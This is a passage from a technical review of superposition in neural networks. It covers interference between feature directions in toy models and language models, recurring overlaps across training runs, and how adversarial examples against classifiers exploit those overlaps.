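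In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that M was zero, and trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 features, with two active on average. Under squared error, the network again computed half the functions and ignored the rest. Under a fourth-power loss, it computed all 100 about equally well. The obvious solution had 28 times the trained network's fourth-power loss. Losses with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

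In the trained network, each feature connects to five to seven neurons with large positive weights and to the others with slightly negative weights. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. To check that the choice of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced to the neurons of another. The second feature's output was then always the largest. The readout is close to a scaled pseudo-inverse of the incoming weights. It also reduces every output to about 81% of its correct value, which lowers the interference on inactive features.

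To test whether the particular choice of neurons matters, the researchers built networks from other patterns. Each network has only three adjustable numbers: the large weight, the small weight and the scale of the readout. The patterns were either random or regular, meaning that every neuron serves the same number of features. In some patterns, the researchers also swapped connections so that pairs of features shared fewer neurons. The last column of the table is the fourth root of the loss ratio, which compares the sizes of the errors themselves.

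| Network | Loss relative to trained network | Error size relative to trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained pattern, three numbers | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Regular pattern, fewer shared neurons | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Random pattern, fewer shared neurons | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| Regular pattern | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| Random pattern | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Half the functions exact, half ignored | 28 | 2.30 |

A random pattern is much better than ignoring half the functions, but its loss is still nearly twice that of the trained network. A few pairs of features that happen to share many neurons probably account for much of the difference. If 100 features each use five random neurons out of 50, about 24 pairs share three or more neurons, and the fourth-power loss weights the resulting large errors heavily. The trained pattern avoids much of this added loss, but so do many other patterns with small overlaps.

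*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) found similar codes in a network that only has to identify which features are active. A Bloom filter records a set compactly by marking several positions for each item, and different items can share positions. In both studies, the trained network did better than the designed alternatives, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

### Random codes catch up in wider networks

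Borobia and colleagues compared trained and random codes over a range of widths, with twice as many features as neurons. For each code, they calculated the number of active features above which at least one feature has no linear readout that works.

With the fourth-power loss, the threshold rose from 4.5 at a width of 50 to 10.5 at a width of 400, while for random codes it rose from 3.2 to 8.9. The trained codes were better at every width, but their advantage fell from 42% to 18%. This fits Vaintrob's claim that random patterns are nearly optimal in large networks. But Borobia and colleagues used the same number of training steps at every width, so the wider networks may have been further from their best solution. With squared error, the threshold stayed close to 1, so at least one feature could not be detected reliably when two were active.

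They also froze a random code and trained only its readout. The trained readout had almost twice the smallest possible total squared interference, but less than a quarter of the fourth-power loss of the readout with the smallest total. Total interference is therefore a poor guide to performance under this loss. When they trained the code and the readout together, the total came within 3% of the minimum for that code.

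### What networks learn when they must compute every AND

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks on the universal-AND task with 100 binary features, usually three of them active at a time. Each feature had its own input, so only the number of neurons was limited. Most pairs of features contain no active feature, and Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active features counted equally.

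Unlike Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction, the trained networks connected every neuron to every feature. The weights into each neuron took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, assigned seemingly at random. The networks used this dense solution even when they had enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 feature pairs its own.

The signs of a neuron's weights from two features determine how the neuron contributes to the readout of their AND, as in Hänni and colleagues' layer with ordinary random weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, the average outputs are as follows.

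| Active features | Both weights positive | Only first weight positive | Only second weight positive | Both weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying the result by 4 gives 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. A third active feature disturbs these outputs. Newgas treats the disturbance as independent noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons.

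Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is of order k²/d for the dense solution and k/(√d log² n) for the sparse construction. The dense solution is therefore better in wide layers when few features are active. Each neuron in the dense network picks up more interference, but each readout can average over far more neurons. Hänni and colleagues kept the connections sparse because their proof needed a limit on the interference at each neuron. The dense solution was found by training, without that constraint, and is harder to bound.

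When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights improved the loss over random weights by only a constant factor. With ten or more features active, the first layer of some networks stayed near its initial values, and these networks relied entirely on the readout.

Training can produce more organized weights when a network has to compute only certain ANDs. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Adler and others in which the signs of such networks' learned weights revealed groups of neurons that served particular outputs.

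### Signs of learned error correction

Of these networks, only Vaintrob's had to remove noise, and it did so in a single step. The fourth-power network keeps interference small through its choice of neurons and its reduced outputs, while Newgas's networks average it out. Neither approach resets slightly wrong values to clean ones or has a later layer that would need clean values. It is still unknown whether training finds anything like the alternating layers of computation and correction that Hänni and colleagues designed.

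There is some indirect evidence from language models. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the activations at an early layer of six models and found that small changes had little effect near the end. If a model removes small errors feature by feature, a change spread over two features should also have less effect than an equally large change along one of them.

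They estimated feature directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", by taking the average difference in activations. For each pair of directions, they measured how far they had to push the activations before the effect passed a fixed threshold, both along each direction and along mixtures of the two. They then fitted the curve

|a|^q + |b|^q = 1,

where a and b are the amounts of change along the two directions, each relative to the amount needed on its own. An exponent q of 2 means that mixtures have as much effect as single directions. A higher exponent means that they have less. A response with an exponent of 2 can single out at most d directions, too few for features in superposition.

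The exponent was about 2.3 for the estimated feature directions and close to 2 for random directions and principal components. In Vaintrob's denoising network, whose features were known, the exponent was also above 2 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the true ones.

The effect in language models is small. With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single-direction change to reach the threshold. If the models responded only when the change along one of the two directions passed its own threshold, the mixture would have to be 41% larger. The result is consistent with partial error correction but far from the complete resetting in the designed networks.

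### Whether a bound can treat trained weights as random

A random model works fairly well for rough estimates of average performance in these networks. In the fourth-power network, a random pattern gave errors only 17% larger than those from trained patterns. But that comparison used a readout calculated for the particular random pattern. The code and its readout are therefore not independent, even when the pattern looks random. If one drew a new pattern and kept the old readout, it would read each feature from the wrong neurons.

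The same problem affects the small differences between individual weights. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the trained pattern but fitted every incoming weight separately instead of using two values, the loss fell from 1.13 to 1.05 times that of the trained network. Independent noise with the same spread would not give this improvement and would probably add errors. A proof that replaces the unexplained part of a weight matrix with random noise would therefore need evidence that the noise has the same effect on the output.

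As with the designed networks, a guarantee for most random patterns does not cover a particular trained one. There are more than 10⁶³² ways to assign five of 50 neurons to each of 100 features. Even if only one in a billion were dangerous, there would be more than 10⁶²³ dangerous patterns, and training might arrive at one of them.

The random model can also overestimate how many active features a network can handle. The codes trained with the fourth-power loss could handle more than random codes, but the language-model matrices that Borobia and colleagues measured could handle fewer. In small networks, this limit can be calculated from the actual weights. Borobia and colleagues' threshold requires solving one linear program per feature, and it covers every combination of active features without assuming that the weights are random.

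## Interference compared across training runs and language models

The trained weights in the previous section often looked random, but a single network rarely shows whether a particular overlap between features is an accident. Training a second network from a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training data, can help. The overlap should recur if something in the data favors it, but should be different if the two features only happened to end up close together.

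This test has to compare the overlaps between feature directions, not the directions themselves, because rotating all the features together changes their directions but not their overlaps. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post by an independent researcher, reports that two transformers trained on the same task from different seeds had activations related by a seemingly random rotation.

### Interference weights

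Superposition also affects the connections between layers. If two layers both store features in superposition, the network has no separate weight for each pair of features, so Olah and colleagues calculate a virtual weight for each pair by multiplying the matrices on the path from one feature to the other. With 10,000 features in each layer and 1,024 dimensions between them, about 20 million adjustable weights determine 100 million virtual ones. Training cannot set all the virtual weights independently, so many unrelated features end up connected by what Olah and colleagues call interference weights.

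In the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, so each one is the overlap of two feature directions. The task only requires a connection from each feature to itself.

Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference weights. In the first, interference is the difference between each virtual weight and the weight the network would learn without superposition. In the second, a virtual weight is real if removing it alone raises the loss, and otherwise it is interference.

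The definitions can disagree about constructive interference. Without superposition, Prieto and colleagues' word autoencoder would not need its connection from "December" to "Christmas", because the input already shows whether "Christmas" is present. But removing the connection from the actual network would probably raise the loss, so the connection is a real weight under the loss definition.

Both definitions are also hard to apply. A network that could set every virtual weight freely might change what its features represent, or learn connections it previously had no room for. Removing weights one at a time misses effects that appear only when several change together. It is also slow, since there are 10¹⁴ virtual weights between two layers that each have ten million features. Olah and colleagues describe all their results as preliminary and say they have low confidence in them.

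### One hundred features and two seeds

To compare interference across training runs, Olah and colleagues trained a toy autoencoder with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was active on 2% of inputs. They stopped training early because this made the weights look more like those of a language model. They then trained a second network from a different seed and plotted the two networks' virtual weights against each other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights were independent, so the overlap between two features in one network did not predict their overlap in the other.

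When they trained the networks to convergence, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more structured, but they still did not agree.

In a one-layer language model that Anthropic had studied earlier, the weights from a feature for Hebrew text to the possible next tokens had a similar distribution to the toy network's weights. Pairs of Anthropic's one-layer models also showed a similar pattern. A feature for Arabic script was active on nearly the same text in two models trained from different seeds (correlation 0.91), but its weights to the output tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Both models had high weights to Arabic tokens, while the weights to other tokens looked like noise.

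In the language model, however, size does not distinguish real weights from interference. A feature for base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, had real and interference weights of similar sizes. To reproduce this similarity, Olah and colleagues trained networks with 128 features in 16 dimensions to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix.

Olah and colleagues had trouble finding suitable settings for their toy networks. With some settings, both training runs reached the same arrangement, so even the interference weights agreed. With others, the runs made different all-or-nothing choices about which weights to use. Even with the best settings, the resemblance to the language model did not last when training continued to convergence. Interference weights are therefore not independent between runs in every toy network. Olah and colleagues chose their settings partly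 to get this independence, because it matched the language model.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested removing many weights at once from a 128-feature network of this type. Its method learns to rank the virtual weights, and the researchers kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. At some cutoffs, the loss fell below that of the original network, so the interference weights were harmful as a group.

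### Arranged codes that differ between runs

The cross-run test shows whether the data determine the overlap between two particular features, but a code can be highly structured even if its overlaps do not recur. When each feature was active on 25% of inputs, Olah and colleagues found the pentagons described earlier. Suppose that 400 interchangeable features form 80 such pentagons in perpendicular planes. The data do not determine which five features share a pentagon, so two features that share one in the first run have only a 1% chance (4/399) of sharing one in the next. Almost every large overlap would fail the test. A proof about either network could still use the fact that each feature receives interference from only four others, with known overlaps.

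When each feature was active on only 0.1% of inputs, the overlaps formed no clean shape but stayed below a limit. This is probably because almost every input has at most one active feature, so a negative bias can cancel small overlaps and training only has to reduce the larger ones.

A worst-case bound depends on the largest overlaps, so the ceiling on overlap size improves the bound even if no individual overlap recurs. Calculating the bound requires only the network's own weights.

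Olah and colleagues also trained a network on two sets of 100 features, where each input activated two features from the same set. Overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within them, and some were very large and negative. These large negative overlaps add no error on the training data, because features from different sets never occur together and the ReLU removes the negative readings. An estimate that treated all 200 features as independent would therefore overstate the error, even if it used the correct distribution of overlaps. An input that activated features from both sets could have a much larger error than any input in the training data.

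### A harmful weight in a one-layer transformer

The resemblance between toy networks and language models is only indirect evidence that language models have interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured these weights directly in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model's inputs and outputs are tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the tokens are known, the weights between them do not depend on any method for finding features. The researchers used learned features for the rest of the model and calculated about 331 million virtual weights in total.

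The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. The model fits 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions, which makes some unwanted connections unavoidable. Other paths usually lower the score of "utions" enough that the weight has little effect on the output.

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. How much a weight changed the output probabilities on real text was a better guide to its importance than its size. When Turner, Wu and Batson removed the 70% of weights with the least effect, the loss rose by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones.

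Some large weights also canceled each other. One feature was active on line breaks, mostly in computer code, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. Position information reached the feature both directly and through attention, and the two inputs nearly canceled at every position. A line fitted to them had a slope of −0.993 and explained 91% of the variance. Treating the inputs as independent would overestimate the variance of their sum by a factor of about 20, and a proof that bounds each path separately would also miss the cancellation.

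An estimate of the average loss on similar text can leave out the least effective 70% of weights, but a proof that covers every possible input must include them, because the other paths might not lower the score of "utions" on some unusual text.

### Overlaps that recur in different language models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined overlaps between features in the same layer and found that some recur in different language models. They conclude that superposition in large language models "is NOT random".

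The researchers used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each for the layers of two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They measured the overlap between feature directions and used a language model to describe each feature. They then looked for pairs of features with overlapping directions but unrelated descriptions.

Some features in Pythia-70M overlap far more than random directions would. The model has 512 dimensions, so the overlap of two random directions is typically about 0.044. Many of the pairs that Gong and colleagues studied had overlaps above 0.4, and a random code with 32,768 directions would almost certainly have none that large. In one layer of the model, 85.5% of overlaps were below 0.1, compared with about 98% in a random code.

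To test the effect of these overlaps, the researchers added one feature's direction to the activations and measured how far the predicted next token moved towards tokens associated with the other feature. Larger overlaps had larger effects, even after controlling for the similarity of the features' descriptions. Some effect is unsurprising, because moving the activations along one direction also moves them along any direction that overlaps it. The effects were much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M. The researchers also tried directions calculated from the gradients of each feature's most typical tokens. These had about ten times the effect, but the effect depended much less on the overlap.

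Gong and colleagues then matched feature pairs between the two models by their descriptions and found 459,229 shared pairs with overlaps above 0.4 and unrelated descriptions. This number is hard to interpret on its own because each sparse autoencoder has about 537 million pairs of features and one description can match many others.

Two language models searched these pairs for less obvious associations, and at least one model found a plausible one in 27.7% of them. In a stricter test, a language model compared 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with pairs that had equally dissimilar descriptions but much less overlap. It picked the strongly overlapping pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the unexplained overlaps may therefore reflect weak associations in text. For example, the researchers suggest that "Beethoven" overlaps with frustration because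 texts about the composer often mention his deafness.

They also tested whether the shared overlaps predict how larger models behave. They placed short texts that activate an overlapping feature before a prompt and measured how often this moved tokens of the target type into the 30 most likely next tokens. The table shows the success rates for texts associated with features that have a large overlap with the target, features with a smaller overlap, random features, and the target feature itself.

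| Target | Model | Large overlap | Smaller overlap | Random | Target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 19.6% | 18.2% | 33.8% |
| Locations | Gemma-2-9B | 12.7% | 11.4% | 10.7% | 10.2% |
| Locations | Llama-3.1-70B | 28.2% | 23.1% | 24.5% | 37.2% |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 32.9% | 30.6% | 56.0% |
| Numbers | Gemma-2-9B | 29.9% | 30.6% | 27.2% | 48.4% |
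| Numbers | Llama-3.1-70B | 8.9% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 49.7% |
| Science | Gemma-2-9B | 20.4% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 46.8% |
| Science | Llama-3.1-70B | 48.2% | 43.6% | 42.2% | 67.3% |

Large overlaps gave a higher success rate than random text in all nine rows, but only by 0.3 to 6 percentage points. In two rows, smaller overlaps worked better than large ones. But in the two small models where the researchers had measured the overlaps, text for strongly overlapping features did worse than random text in two of six tests. Several other types of target showed no clear transfer. On average, the shared overlaps have a small effect on larger models, but they do not reliably predict the effect of a particular pair.

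Estimating every overlap from a random code would miss the pairs with overlaps above 0.4. The transfer results could help identify which pairs to check in a new model, but a proof about that model would still require its actual overlaps, because the pattern recurs only on average.

### Why the average overlap does not settle the question

The results from toy networks and language models are compatible. The features in the 100-feature network were independent and interchangeable, so nothing in the data favored overlap between any particular pair. Real text contains many weak correlations, and two features with unrelated descriptions can occur in similar contexts. The studies also measured different things. The Arabic feature's noisy weights were for tokens that rarely follow Arabic text, so the data hardly constrain them, whereas Gong and colleagues selected unusually large overlaps within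 a layer. A language model could have a few large overlaps that recur across training runs and many small ones that differ from run to run.

Liu and colleagues measured overlaps in language models without sparse autoencoders by treating each token as a feature and its row in the model's output matrix as the feature's direction. They studied models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

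A random code also has a mean squared overlap of 1/d, but this match does not show that the models' codes are random. With 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions, the lowest possible mean square is 0.98/d, which is almost the same. The average also hardly changes if a small fraction of pairs have large overlaps. If 125,000 of the 1.25 billion pairs had an overlap of 0.5, the mean square would rise by only about 2.5%. Overlaps as large as those Gong and colleagues found could therefore be present without visibly changing the average.

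The variation in the size of overlaps is more informative. In toy networks whose features had similar frequencies, Liu and colleagues found that overlaps among the well-represented features varied much less than in a random code and were nearly equal in size, as in codes that meet the Welch bound. When some features were much more frequent than others, the variation could exceed that of a random code, because frequent features had small overlaps while rare features overlapped heavily with one another. In some networks, the mean squared overlap of the rare features was close to 1 and barely fell as the width increased.

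For k unrelated active features with value 1, the 1/d rule gives an average squared interference of k/d, the same as for a random code. This estimate can be far too low for rare features.

### Artifacts of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders only estimate a model's features, and the estimates vary with the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features had only 30% of them in common. An overlap between two features may therefore fail to recur in a second autoencoder trained on the same language model. A comparison of language models from two training runs should first compare two autoencoders trained on one of the models, to measure how much of the disagreement comes from the autoencoders.

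Some overlaps might also recur because a sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the model into several with similar directions. If this happened in both models and the descriptions were poor, the pieces could look like unrelated features that overlap in both. Gong and colleagues repeated their main experiments with descriptions from another language model and got consistent results. This makes errors specific to one describing model a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out splitting.

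Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore does not show that the directions, or the overlaps between them, are properties of the model.

Borobia and colleagues found little excess interference when they trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a model with random weights. The training method alone therefore does not produce much excess overlap, though it might on activations with more structure.

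### Which features can interfere

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental from structural interference, and the two should give different results in the cross-run test. In incidental interference, unrelated features share dimensions to save space. These features usually have many possible partners, so they should often have different ones in another run. In structural interference, features share dimensions because they are related, so they should stay together across runs.

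The shape that features form may not show whether their interference reflects a relationship between them. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate structural interference with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, unrelated features formed the same shapes.

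For a bound, it is enough to know which features share dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues find this from the eigenspaces of F = WWᵀ, which does not depend on how one numbers the features. In the example, F has an eigenvalue of 3/2 on the plane of the triangle and 2 on the line of the pair. For each feature i, they calculate the fraction pᵢₑ of its squared length that lies in eigenspace e. Parts of two directions in different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

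|wᵢ · wⱼ| ≤ |wᵢ||wⱼ| Σ √(pᵢₑ pⱼₑ),

where the sum runs over the eigenspaces. "Rock" and "heads" share none, so their overlap is zero. A worst-case bound for "rock" only has to cover "paper" and "scissors", however many other games the network represents in perpendicular dimensions.

This inequality does not help with a random code, because each direction is spread over all the eigenspaces. With 10,000 features in 1,024 dimensions, it only limits a typical overlap to about 0.64, while the actual size is about 0.03. It also cannot separate identical shapes. If a network contains 1,024 perpendicular antipodal pairs, they all share one eigenvalue and form a single eigenspace, so one has to find the pairs from the individual overlaps.

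The eigenvalues can be compared across runs without matching features. They stay the same if the activations rotate or the features exchange places, so two networks with the same pentagons would have the same eigenvalues even if different features formed them. However, random codes of the same size also have nearly the same eigenvalues. In the example with 10,000 features, their eigenvalues range from about 4.5 to 17, while a code that covers the space evenly has 1,024 equal eigenvalues of about 9.8. Similar eigenvalues in two runs are therefore evidence of an arranged code only if they also differ from those of a random code.

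## Adversarial inputs that exploit interference

Even when interference differs between training runs, the overlaps between features are fixed in any one trained network. Someone who has the weights can calculate how each feature affects each readout, then choose an input for which the interfering contributions add up instead of canceling. This is one possible explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network err. In image classifiers, these changes can be too small for people to notice.

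Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that adversarial inputs can exploit interference between features in superposition. In an autoencoder without superposition, the weights from all the features to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only the first feature can change that output. With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is small, and an attacker can raise the output by slightly increasing the second and fourth features and decreasing the third.

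### Adding up small overlaps

In the random code with 10,000 features in 1,024 dimensions, the readout of an absent feature should be 0. Suppose an attacker changes k other features by 0.004 each. If the signs of the changes are random, their contributions to this readout mostly cancel and the sum grows like √k. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of that feature's overlap with the absent feature, every contribution is positive and the sum grows like k.

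| Features changed | Typical change in the readout, random signs | Change in the readout, matched signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| All 9,999 | 0.013 | 1.0 |

The last change makes the absent feature read as present. The change has a total length of 0.4, a tenth of the length of an input with 16 features active at value 1. Interference also grows linearly in k when an adversary chooses which k features are fully active, as *The Ball and the Box* shows for pairwise AND.

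The most efficient attack changes each feature in proportion to its overlap. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of length η moves the linear readout of feature i by at most

η √(Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²),

where the sum runs over all features, including i. For directions of length 1, the square root equals 1/√Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the feature dimensionality from the toy autoencoders. It is 1 for a feature with its own dimension and about 3.3 in the random code.

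Rearranging the directions cannot remove this weakness. The minimum total of squared overlaps from the first section implies that the average of 1/Dᵢ is at least n/d for any code with unit-length directions. A better arrangement can therefore help only through the nonlinear part of the readout. A negative bias removes small interference, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can make the total interference large enough to overcome it.

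### Toy autoencoders under attack

Elhage and colleagues attacked their autoencoders with input changes of up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying the probability that a feature is active from 1 to 0.1, which changes how many features the network stores. When they calculated attacks from the weights, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

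Gorton and Lewis also used attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Vulnerability again rose with superposition but dropped sharply when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs. They could not explain the drop, but they conjecture that some arrangements are harder to exploit than others, even at the same number of features per dimension.

Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs, so the experiment does not vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that this makes their result conservative, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to work through.

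### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers, treating each class as a feature. In their toy task, the input contains one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input linearly into d dimensions, then calculates a score for each of the n classes. An attack succeeds if it changes the network's answer but not the correct class, which the researchers recalculate from the changed input.

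To make the network choose class t instead of class s, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores. In the trained networks, the input numbers for each class c enter the compressed layer along nearly the same direction w_c that the network uses to read the class's score. The most efficient attack therefore changes the numbers for class c in proportion to

w_c · (w_t − w_s).

Suppose three classes have directions in the same plane, and the first two are at right angles. If the third lies midway between them, an attack that pushes an input from the first class toward the second does not change the third class's score. If the third is 45° from the first and 135° from the second, the same attack lowers the third class's score by more than it changes either of the others. An attack can therefore look arbitrary even when the overlaps between directions fully determine its effects.

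Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient while keeping the total change within a limit. They measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random changes, it was about 0.

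This agreement is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because a gradient attack on any linear classifier follows a similar formula, whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone does not establish the cause. In a separate test on the largest network, the similarity was 0.97 for projected gradient descent, 0.79 for a method that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, and 0.55 for a random search.

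Varying the number of classes per dimension gives more direct evidence. With one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This is nearly true by definition, because an attack that leaves the correct class unchanged cannot fool a network that always picks the largest sum. The table shows accuracy on attacked inputs, which also counts inputs the network got wrong before the attack.

| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
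|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy was 92.0% for five classes in five dimensions. In two dimensions, it was 75.8% for four classes and 31.0% for six. Adding classes may make the task harder in other ways, but this does not explain the whole decline.

### When attacks transfer

Attacks designed for one network often work on another, which is hard to explain if each network's interference arises by chance in its own training run. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two of their linear networks have the same best attacks if the networks' feature directions differ only by a rotation, because a rotation doesn't change the overlaps between directions.

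They then tested how the data affect the arrangement. In one data set, the inputs were independent. In another, classes came in pairs that were active together. In a third, the classes formed a circle, and neighbors tended to be active together. They trained ten networks on each kind of data and compared all 45 pairs of networks.

| Training data | Correlation between two networks' overlaps (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
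|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Circle of classes | 0.92 | 98% |

Keeping the weights secret offers little protection when the data largely determine the overlaps, because an attacker could train a substitute network on similar data and use its overlaps instead. If the overlaps are specific to one training run, the attacker needs more information about that network.

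### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they varied the layer's width from 2 to 10. For each successful attack, they measured how much it changed the score of every class other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with the pattern predicted from the class directions.

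The correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions, 0.81 with 3, 0.59 with 5 and 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. One attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because ten scores calculated from two numbers cannot all change independently.

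This effect also occurred without a narrow layer. In that case, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that explained 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Networks trained from different seeds arranged the classes similarly, with related classes such as cats and dogs close together. But when the researchers started from a model pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100%, the classes were almost evenly spaced, and their order differed between runs. Attacks based on these overlaps might therefore transfer less well between highly accurate classifiers, but Stevinson and colleagues report transfer rates only for the toy networks.

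### What adversarial training does to overlaps

Adversarial training includes attacked inputs in the training data. When Gorton and Lewis trained their autoencoders on equal parts ordinary and attacked inputs, the networks became less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, the adversarially trained one had about half as much average interference between different features, though the features were still arranged in similar shapes. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition this way, but they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input length to eliminate it.

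In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) compared adversarially trained autoencoders with ordinary ones of the same size. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features at each of four sparsity levels, and the features they kept were closer to antipodal arrangements.

Elimadi then made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level. At the two highest sparsity levels, ordinary training kept all 100 features.

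This result is unsurprising given the choice of values. The attacks had a length of about 1, several times the largest value of a weak feature, so they could easily erase or imitate one. Dropping a weak feature also adds a squared error of at most 0.04, compared with up to 36 for a strong feature.

Elimadi's experiments support the idea that training for robustness makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to share the dimensions. They do not show that reducing overlaps makes a network robust, because a weak feature would be just as easy to imitate if it had a dimension to itself. Gorton and Lewis's experiment with different sparsity levels is evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable, but only in toy networks.

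The evidence from larger networks conflicts. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and found that the activations of more robust versions were easier to reconstruct. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, although Shi and colleagues note that other differences between the versions could affect reconstruction.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead estimated the number of features from how evenly a network's activity is spread over the features of a sparse autoencoder. After adversarial training, this estimate as much as doubled in small networks that distinguished two classes, but fell by as much as 60% in those that distinguished ten. In the deeper layers of ResNet-18, it rose as much as fourfold. The estimate tended to rise in wider networks and fall in narrower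 ones. Robustness can therefore improve without the estimate falling, though this measure does not show whether the overlaps between features became less harmful.

### Fragile features as a competing explanation

Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2019, which Elimadi summarizes. Classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct class but that a small change to the input can disrupt. On this view, adversarial examples come from the data and do not require overlapping directions.

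In one experiment, Ilyas et al. altered images so that a classifier chose a wrong class, labeled the images with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The new network still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained useful information. Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition could give the same result if the alterations activate useful features through those features' overlap with others. Gorton and Lewis did not test this, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

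If fragility is a property of a pattern in the data, changing how much the feature directions overlap should not affect it, whereas if it comes from interference, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another. Results from the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues support the interference explanation, because no class had weaker evidence than the others and attacks became more effective as more classes shared each dimension. Adversarial examples can therefore occur without non-robust features.

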